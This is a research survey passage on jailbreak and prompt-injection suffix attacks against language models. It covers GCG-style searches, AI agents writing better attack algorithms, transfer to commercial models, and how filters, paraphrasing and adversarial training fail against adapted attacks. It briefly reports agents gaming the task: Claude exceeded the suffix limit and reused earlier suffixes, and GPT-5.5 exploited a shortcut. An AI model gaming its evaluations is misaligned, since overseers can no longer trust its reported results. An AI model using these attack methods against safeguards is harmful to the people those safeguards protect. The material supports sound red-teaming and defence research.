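Most of the changes described above lowered the loss, but tuning plain GCG also lowered it, from 4.43 to 3.26, about as low as the best successor reached with default settings. Much of a newer method's apparent lead could therefore come from comparing it with a badly configured GCG. Tuning on one model can also raise the loss on others. Tuning ADC cut the loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised it on Llama 2 from 6.63 to 10.89.

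A method's performance can depend heavily on the task. GCG++ had far outperformed GCG on Llama 2 chat, partly because its target fitted the model's usual answer format. With random targets, it loses that advantage and does worse than GCG. *Claudini* itself warns that a low rank on this test doesn't make a method weak.

The paper's formula sums the losses of the ten target tokens, but the reported losses look like per-token averages. A uniform guess among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for ten, while the worst method's reported loss on that model was only 14.6. If the figures are averages, a loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1% for each target token. Most of these searches were still far from producing the target when the budget ran out.

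### Whether the search needs gradients

Random search is the simplest alternative. It changes a token at random, measures the loss, and keeps the change if the loss falls. The attacker needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. A well-known attack of this kind, by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), combines random search with a handwritten prompt and with starting strings chosen for each model. It optimizes only the probability of the answer's first token.

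The experiment with predicted gradients doesn't settle whether such a search is enough. Its random baseline used a single random suffix without testing alternatives, so the experiment shows only that searching helps. A direct test would replace GCG's shortlists with random ones and keep the exact tests.

*Claudini* comes closer because it includes four methods that use no gradients. It tested the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues without the handwritten prompt and special starting strings, and with the whole random string as the target. Random search had an average loss of 12.33, and RAILS, a gradient-free method from 2026, had 13.01. The best of the four had 10.51, compared with 4.43 for GCG. On Llama 2, the loss was 9.82 for random search and 11.11 for RAILS. Both are close to the 10.4 that a uniform guess would give, so neither method had made much progress towards the target.

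Computing the gradient takes less than 1% of GCG's budget, so a random search on the same budget can test about as many swaps. The large difference in loss therefore suggests that using the gradient to shortlist swaps helps a lot on this task, although the methods also differ in other ways.

GCG++ did well on Llama 2 chat even without gradients, but many different suffixes can work on that task, while almost no suffix makes a model likely to output ten random tokens. Attackers can do without gradients when the target is easy to reach and they have a good prompt or starting string.

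### Searches written by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could write better search algorithms. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of all 33 methods. The agent wrote a new method, ran it on a few random targets, looked at the loss and tried again. It ran 100 such experiments, first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then on Llama-2-7B and finally on Gemma-7B.

On new targets for Qwen, the strongest published method had a loss of 4.02, which tuning reduced to 2.45. The agent's best search, version 82, reached 0.26. If these losses are averages per token, the typical probability of a target token was 2% with the published method, 9% after tuning, and 77% with the agent's search.

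Version 82 makes two small changes to ADC. It uses a milder form of Li and colleagues' altered gradient, and it sums the losses from ADC's starting points instead of averaging them, so that using more starting points doesn't make each one's steps smaller. The agent first combined these parts in version 26, and version 82 is the best of 46 variants that change only the settings.

The advantage is much less consistent on other models. The agent never used the last two models in the table during development.

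| Model | ADC, default settings | Li and colleagues, both changes, tuned | Version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.63 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 4.25 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.57 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.47 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

On Llama 2, version 82 did slightly worse than plain GCG (4.15), even though the agent had run more than 40 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the original ADC did much better than version 82. Version 82 still ties with another of the agent's designs for the lowest average, but its general advantage is smaller than its lead on Qwen.

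The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm in the agents' work, which mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings. The few new ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the development targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The researchers suspect that their set-up is partly responsible, because the agents could learn only from complete attack runs and couldn't easily test a half-formed idea.

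In a separate run against a safeguard classifier, a model that screens messages for harmful content, Claude's searches outperformed the published ones on new requests, but late in the run Claude began to cheat. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random seeds, and started new runs from the best earlier suffix. These tricks lowered the loss on the development request but did not help on others. Jia and colleagues also started from an earlier suffix, which cut their average to 64 rounds. This counts as cheating only if the budget has to cover the earlier search.

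OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the random-target task within eight attempts. The 15 tokens had room for the ten-token target, so it put the target into the starting text. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, but the researchers excluded it because it did not improve the search. GPT-5.5's best version without the shortcut had a loss of 2.10. The shortcut also confirms that very good solutions existed, so the published methods had high losses because their searches failed to find them, as in Carlini and colleagues' brute-force tests.

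### Why published success rates disagree

*Claudini* recommends that anyone proposing a new attack tune the older methods as carefully as their own, but few papers do this. Reported results for GCG also vary widely. When GCG searches for a separate suffix for each request, its success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model is reported as 56% by Zou and colleagues, 54% by Jia and colleagues, 40% by Eddoubi and colleagues, 38% by Li and colleagues and 34.5% in *HarmBench*. The short searches in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* give 17.2%.

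Comparing success rates across papers can mislead because their GCG baselines differ. Li and colleagues' full method succeeded on 68% of requests, compared with a GCG baseline of 38%, while Jia and colleagues' version with several swaps succeeded on 72%, compared with a baseline of 54%.

Budgets differ too. Zhang and Wei stopped their attacks on single requests after 20 rounds to measure speed. This favors methods that improve quickly, even if GCG would catch up within its usual 500 rounds. Counting rounds can also mislead, because one method's round may take far more computation than another's.

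The papers also define success differently. Zhang and Wei counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They admit that this check is controversial and can err in both directions. Under the same rule, Mistral's answers counted as successes on 42.5% of requests without any attack, compared with 3.0% for Vicuna. Jia and colleagues used such a check only as a first filter, then had ChatGPT and a person review the remaining answers.

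A search can produce its target opening without getting a harmful answer. Li and colleagues got the exact target opening for 87% of requests, but a classifier judged only 68% of the answers harmful. At least 19% of requests therefore produced the opening but no answer judged harmful, and further lowering the loss on that opening may not help with them.

### Rewarding the whole answer

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by scoring complete answers. In one of its examples, GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability above 60%, but the model went on to answer harmlessly. The paper replaces the fixed opening with the expected score of the model's answers:

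maximise E[R(y)], where y is an answer drawn from p(y | x)

Here x is the prompt and R(y) is a judge's score for how harmful the answer y is. The judge is usually another language model. If its scores are accurate probabilities, this expected score is the probability of getting a harmful answer.

The judge reads finished text, so the search can't run a backward pass through its score. REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, avoids the need to do so. It draws K answers and estimates the gradient as

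Σᵢ [R(yᵢ) − bᵢ] ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where bᵢ is the average score of the other answers. Suppose three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the search tries to make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. GCG can use this gradient to make its shortlist and the matching loss to test swaps.

At the start of an attack, an aligned model refuses nearly every time, so random answers would all score close to zero and would not guide the search. The method therefore uses up to four chosen answers: one that begins with the usual target opening or comes from an earlier attack, one random answer, the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, and the most likely harmful answer found so far. It cuts answers off at 128 tokens during the search. A small adjustment to bᵢ keeps the weights from vanishing when all the answers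 score the same.

The new objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B and raised it from 2% to 50% against a version of Llama 3 with an added defence. Both comparisons kept GCG's other settings the same, but each round takes more computation with the new objective, because the model has to generate answers and the search has to test every swap against several of them. The gains therefore don't show how the two objectives compare at equal compute.

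In *Claudini*, the same method came close to last, with an average loss of about 16. The researchers had to replace the harmfulness judge with a score for how many tokens matched the random target. A model's own answers almost never match random tokens, so the score probably gave the search almost no guidance.

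## Transfer to other models, detection and defences

The companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep their models' weights private, but this offers little protection if strings found on an open model also work reliably on a closed one.

### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes to test transfer to other models. They found two by searching on 25 requests with Vicuna 7B and 13B. The search for the third also used two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 test requests.

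| Text after the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
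| Any of the above suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row allows four attempts per request, so it overstates how often a single string succeeds. The attack had even more chances against PaLM 2, because Zou and colleagues drew eight answers each time and counted a success if any one was harmful. If every answer had the same independent chance of being harmful, a rate of 36.1% over eight answers would mean about 5% per answer.

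The totals in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. By any of these figures, the attack worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 and almost never on Claude 2, where it succeeded on eight requests (2.1%).

Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Adding Guanaco to the search made the attack much more successful on Claude Instant but not on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes more than doubled the success rate of the Vicuna suffixes on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to understand the prompt and asked for clarification.

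Longer searches sometimes made transfer worse. In the first half of the four-model search, the loss fell steeply and success on the commercial models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on those models declined. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting. Early swaps probably exploit weaknesses that many models share, while later ones fit the suffix to peculiarities of the source models. A search method that reaches a lower loss may therefore produce strings that transfer less well.

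### Disagreement over how far suffixes transfer

The same paper reports success rates near 100% on several open models that the search had not used. Some of those models refuse so rarely that the suffix may not be why they complied. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, ran a similar attack using Vicuna and Guanaco. The open model Falcon complied with 70% of harmful requests with the suffix and 78% without it. On two other open models, MPT and ChatGLM, the suffix succeeded only 12% and 4% of the time.

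In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) measured the effect of a suffix by subtracting the success rate without it from the rate with it. They repeated Zou and colleagues' searches three times for each set of source models, tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models, and used a separate classifier to judge the answers. Some suffixes transferred to MPT and Guanaco, but the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling.

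The developers of those three models trained them with preference optimisation, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas Vicuna and most of the other vulnerable models had only learned to imitate good answers. To test whether imitating a robust model could make another model robust, Meade and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 2 on answers from its chat version. The copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of unsafe requests on average across five benchmarks, about as few as the original, yet searches run directly on it quickly found suffixes that worked. A model can evidently learn to refuse unsafe requests that have no suffix while remaining easy to attack.

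Meade and colleagues also ran searches on the preference-trained models themselves and again found no consistent transfer, not even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence, because many of those suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimised on. On Llama 2 13B, the average gain was 4 percentage points, or one request out of 25. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both versions of Llama 2 produced no harmful answers from either. These results add to the suspicion that Zou and colleagues' 84% on Llama 2 7B came from an unusually good suffix, although Meade and colleagues used a stricter judge, more varied requests and a 24-hour limit on each search.

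The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, and they don't deny that transferable suffixes exist. They object that most runs fail to find one, so a single good suffix is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

They also caution against drawing conclusions in either direction from results on commercial models. The provider may have added filters or patched the model against published suffixes, and an outside researcher can't distinguish the effects of those measures from robustness in the model itself.

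### Transfer to newer models

Later measurements mostly support the sceptical view of transfer. In 2026, Xu and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna and got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo to 82% of requests. The test requests included the 25 used in the search, which probably raised that figure. Their method did better than GCG on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models, but its success rates there were still low.

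*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested whether prompt injection attacks transfer to models released in 2025. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read while doing something else for its user. The searches ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and produced suffixes for single tasks and universal suffixes meant for many tasks.

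| Target model | Single-task suffixes | Universal suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The suffixes kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times as large, but lost nearly all of it on models outside it. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and one small source model, whereas Zou and colleagues had found that using more varied source models could improve transfer.

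Suffixes can fail to transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) describes a defence that trains a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, to make suffix searches fail. Suffixes found on the original model had almost no effect on the adapted one, and vice versa. Because this adapter was trained to disrupt the search, other adapters may not block transfer.

Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction between two models than in the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, the less strongly aligned model, than Qwen's did to Llama. Some suffixes also worked on many more requests than others from the same model, so an average over suffixes can hide a few that transfer well.

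### Perplexity filters

A suffix that does work usually looks like random text, so a defender can try to detect it by its high perplexity. For a text X of n tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token:

log PPL(X) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities is 1.54, so the perplexity is e^1.54, or about 4.6. Choosing among about 4.6 equally likely tokens each time would give the same perplexity. A perplexity filter blocks or flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold.

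A long ordinary message can hide a short suffix, because the formula averages over the whole text. If 80 ordinary tokens have an average negative logarithm of 3 and 20 suffix tokens have an average of 10, the average for the whole message is 4.4. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 81, compared with about 20 for the ordinary part alone. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by checking short stretches separately. A window that falls inside the suffix would have a perplexity of about 22,000.

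Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter just high enough to let through every AdvBench request without a suffix. The filter caught at least 99% of the prompts with GCG suffixes on each of five models when it scored the whole text, and practically all of them when it scored ten-token windows.

The filters also flagged ordinary messages. Jain and colleagues ran them on harmless instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. Averaged over the five models, the whole-text filter flagged 6.3% of the instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, though the windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%. Attacks are presumably rare, so most flagged messages would be innocent. If ten messages in 10,000 contained a suffix, a windowed filter that caught all ten would also flag about 890 others. Jain and colleagues consider dropping that many messages untenable,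 and suggest using the filter to decide which messages need further checks.

### What likelier text costs the attacker

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is effective and has low perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to the loss. Once most suffixes passed the whole-text filter, only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack succeeded about as often as the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix helped somewhat. At the best length they tried, the attack succeeded on 52% of requests without a filter, but only 32% of those prompts passed the windowed filter. They concluded that the text search methods of 2023 were too weak to meet both aims at once, whereas attacks on images easily handle combined goals.

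Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, dispute that conclusion. They wanted a measure of likelihood that doesn't depend on any one language model, so they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

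where C is the number of times the token or pair occurs. They add one to each count so that an unseen pair gets a small probability instead of zero. Their filter takes windows of eight tokens, which contain seven pairs, and computes the perplexity from those pairs. It rejects a text if any window exceeds 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

This filter stopped almost all unmodified GCG suffixes. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to use only text that passes the filter, and compared their success rates on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models. The strongest was the random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, which adds a handwritten prompt. Three of the others were already designed to produce readable text. AutoDAN evolves a prompt with help from a language model, PAIR has a language model rewrite the request, and BEAST builds a suffix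 from tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

| Attack | Average success, no filter | Average success, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with handwritten prompt | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

GCG and random search, which normally produce unlikely text, succeeded slightly less often but still beat the three searches designed for readable text. The drop was larger on Llama 2 7B, where GCG fell from 36% to 24% and random search from 82% to 63%. Random search's handwritten prompt probably explains part of its lead, because the prompt is already readable and the filter mainly constrains the tokens around it.

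Testing only with GCG would also have made Llama 3.1 8B look safer than the older Llama 2 7B. GCG, adapted to the filter, succeeded on 7% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 24% of requests to Llama 2 7B. Adapted random search succeeded on 96% and 63%.

Boreiko and colleagues compared their token-pair filter with one like Jain and colleagues', which uses the target model's own perplexity, on 50 of the requests to Llama 2 7B. Random search succeeded on 90% without a filter and on 62% with either one. The median attack took 1.5 times as much computation with the token-pair filter and 6.8 times as much with the other. On a graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 6.8-fold increase would lengthen the attack from about six minutes to 39. Boreiko and colleagues argue that a defence that only slows the search gives a false sense of security. Jain and colleagues count the extra computation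 as a real benefit, since attacks on text already need so much more of it than attacks on images.

A stricter filter stops more attacks. With a threshold that passes only 95% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama 2 7B. But the share of rejected messages depends heavily on the language. Even the lenient threshold, which rejected 0.3% of the English HarmBench requests, rejected 29% of their German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish, but none of the Chinese or Korean. A service that rejected more than a quarter of German messages would hardly be usable for German speakers, though Boreiko and colleagues call the rates for the simpler languages relatively low. They recommend balanced training text and tokenizers suited to each language.

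### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

Some defences change the prompt instead of checking it for an attack. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the target model. A paraphrase should keep the meaning of a normal request but lose the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix.

They also tested retokenisation, which splits the same text into different tokens. The tokenizers of these models start with small pieces and merge them by fixed rules. Skipping some merges at random might split "studying" into "study" and "ing", so the model receives different IDs from those the search had chosen. The table shows the results with 40% of the merges skipped.

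| Model | Request alone | With suffix | Suffix, then paraphrased | Suffix, then retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |
| Falcon 7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did not make either model refuse more than it already did, so a model that answers harmful requests even without a suffix remains unsafe. Alpaca improved slightly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request and passed on its refusal instead.

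Retokenisation was a much weaker defence, and it unexpectedly raised Vicuna's rate of harmful answers to requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%. Vicuna's training had apparently taught it to refuse requests split into their usual tokens more reliably than the same requests split into unusual ones. Jain and colleagues suggest training models on randomly split text as well, but did not test this.

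Both methods made the models less useful. Paraphrasing lowered performance on AlpacaEval by roughly 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. This may be partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. With retokenisation, Vicuna's win rate on the same benchmark fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Jain and colleagues therefore favour paraphrasing only messages flagged by a detector, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of none.

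Neither defence was tested against a strong attack adapted to it. Jain and colleagues did show that such an attack on paraphrasing is possible in principle. They used another open model as the paraphraser and found an input that made it return a chosen ten-token adversarial string exactly. This required the paraphraser's weights, and they expect the task to be much harder when the attacker has neither the weights nor the instructions given to the paraphraser.

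### Training against attacks

Adversarial training tries to fix the model itself. At each training step, the developer searches for inputs that break the current model, then adjusts the weights so that it handles them properly. For harmful requests xⱼ and attack strings t, the aim is

minimise over θ: Σⱼ maxₜ ℓ(θ, xⱼ ⊕ t)

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ is a loss that is low when the model refuses. The inner maximum is the attack, and the developer has to solve it again as the weights change.

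In adversarial training on images, fewer than ten gradient steps are enough to find an attack at each training step. For text, HarmBench puts the time to generate one GCG suffix at 20 minutes, so generating 10,000 for training would occupy one data-centre graphics card for 139 days. Jain and colleagues considered running such a search during training infeasible. They instead mixed harmful prompts written by people into ordinary instructions and trained the model to refuse the harmful ones.

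Adding harmful prompts to the training data did not stop the attacks. When LLaMA was trained on the mixture, 96% of attacks with suffixes succeeded, the same as when it was trained without the harmful prompts, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48.5% to 45.0%. Further training of an existing chat model lowered the success rate of requests without a suffix from 95% to 89%, but attacks with suffixes still succeeded 95% of the time.

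Stronger measures made the model unusable. Training it only on prompts it should refuse soon made it refuse everything. When Jain and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the harmful answers in their dataset, it responded to most instructions by repeating words such as "cannot". Even with fewer harmful prompts in the mixture, it ended up repeating a single token.

Searching over embeddings instead of tokens, as Schwinn and colleagues did, would greatly reduce the compute needed for the inner step. Earlier researchers had trained language models on altered embeddings to improve ordinary performance rather than robustness. Such training also uses compute on vectors that no text can produce. Noisy embeddings gave Ebrahimi and colleagues' classifier only weak protection, which is a reason for caution.

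Many newer defences train on a fixed collection of attacks, which avoids running a search at every training step. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested three of these defences. Circuit Breakers, a defence against harmful requests, failed in 100% of cases against an attack that used reinforcement learning to write its prompts. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, also failed in every case tested. The paper compares this with early work on images, where training on precomputed attacks also failed against new ones. It concludes that only running the search during training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in that search. The GCG-resistant model in HarmBench is consistent with this conclusion.

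### The Meta-SecAlign test

The third defence was Meta-SecAlign, a family of Llama 3 models trained to resist prompt injection. Their input format separates the user's trusted instructions from untrusted material such as a web page, and the models are trained to follow only the trusted instructions.

*Claudini* used Meta-SecAlign to test whether the search algorithms written by its AI agents worked beyond the random-target task. The researchers put each of 50 harmless instructions in the trusted part of the input. In the untrusted part, they put an injection with a 20-token suffix, meant to make the model write only the word "Hacked" instead of following the instruction.

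On the 70-billion-parameter model, the best search algorithms developed by Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded on all 50 instructions. GPT-5.5's best algorithm succeeded on 92%, and the best earlier method, after automatic tuning, on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, with a tenth of the computing budget, Kimi's algorithm reached 92% and Claude's 84%. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, none of which had Meta-SecAlign's training.

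All the searches used the model's gradients, so the result doesn't apply directly to an attacker without the weights. Eliciting one word is also much easier than eliciting a harmful sequence of actions. But even the older method's 82% success rate would be enough to show that the trained separation between trusted and untrusted text fails. In practice, the agents' algorithms matter more where older methods fail outright.

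*The Attacker Moves Second* tested Meta-SecAlign on a more realistic benchmark, in which an assistant uses tools to carry out tasks. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. A search that adapted its text to the model's responses succeeded 96% of the time.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* found the same gap across 12 defences. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero, after testing with old attack strings or unadapted standard methods such as GCG. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

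| Defence | How it works | Success of an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark or repeat the trusted instructions | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | screen messages with a separate detector | above 90% |
| PIGuard | screens messages with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | runs the model again with a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

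MELON's figure is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. The attack still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker lacked that knowledge. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design, because designs rarely stay secret for long.

None of the 12 defences is a perplexity filter, which flags unlikely text. Such a filter would probably miss many of the successful attack strings, because they are fluent sentences that resemble office notices or ordinary instructions. For a similar reason, the detectors in the table could not flag such messages without also flagging many more harmless ones.

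Gradient-guided search also works directly on detectors, since they are neural networks too. In *Claudini*, the best agent-written search succeeded against OpenAI's safeguard classifier, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, on 80% of 40 new dangerous requests, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. An attacker who gets past the classifier still needs an answer from the model behind it.

Researchers disagree about how much computation to allow an attacker when testing a defence. Jain and colleagues limit the attacker's budget and often assume that parts of the defence stay secret, as they do in commercial products. *The Attacker Moves Second* sets no tight limit, on the grounds that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards. The right assumption depends on what the defence protects. Requiring an hour of computing for each attack may deter casual misuse,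 but it matters little when an attacker needs only one successful attack and can reuse it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* calls current gradient methods "still unreliable" for testing and generally recommends attacks that work on text directly, such as reinforcement learning, human testing, and a search in which a language model suggests changes to the best prompts so far. On a selected set of cases, this search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers succeeded in every case. The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 competition participants, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would beat the search.

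Gradient methods worked in some of these tests. One succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, almost as often as reinforcement learning, and the later results on Meta-SecAlign show how much a better algorithm can improve an attack. *Claudini* proposes that new defences should at least withstand attacks designed by AI agents. *The Attacker Moves Second* also recommends that developers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try.
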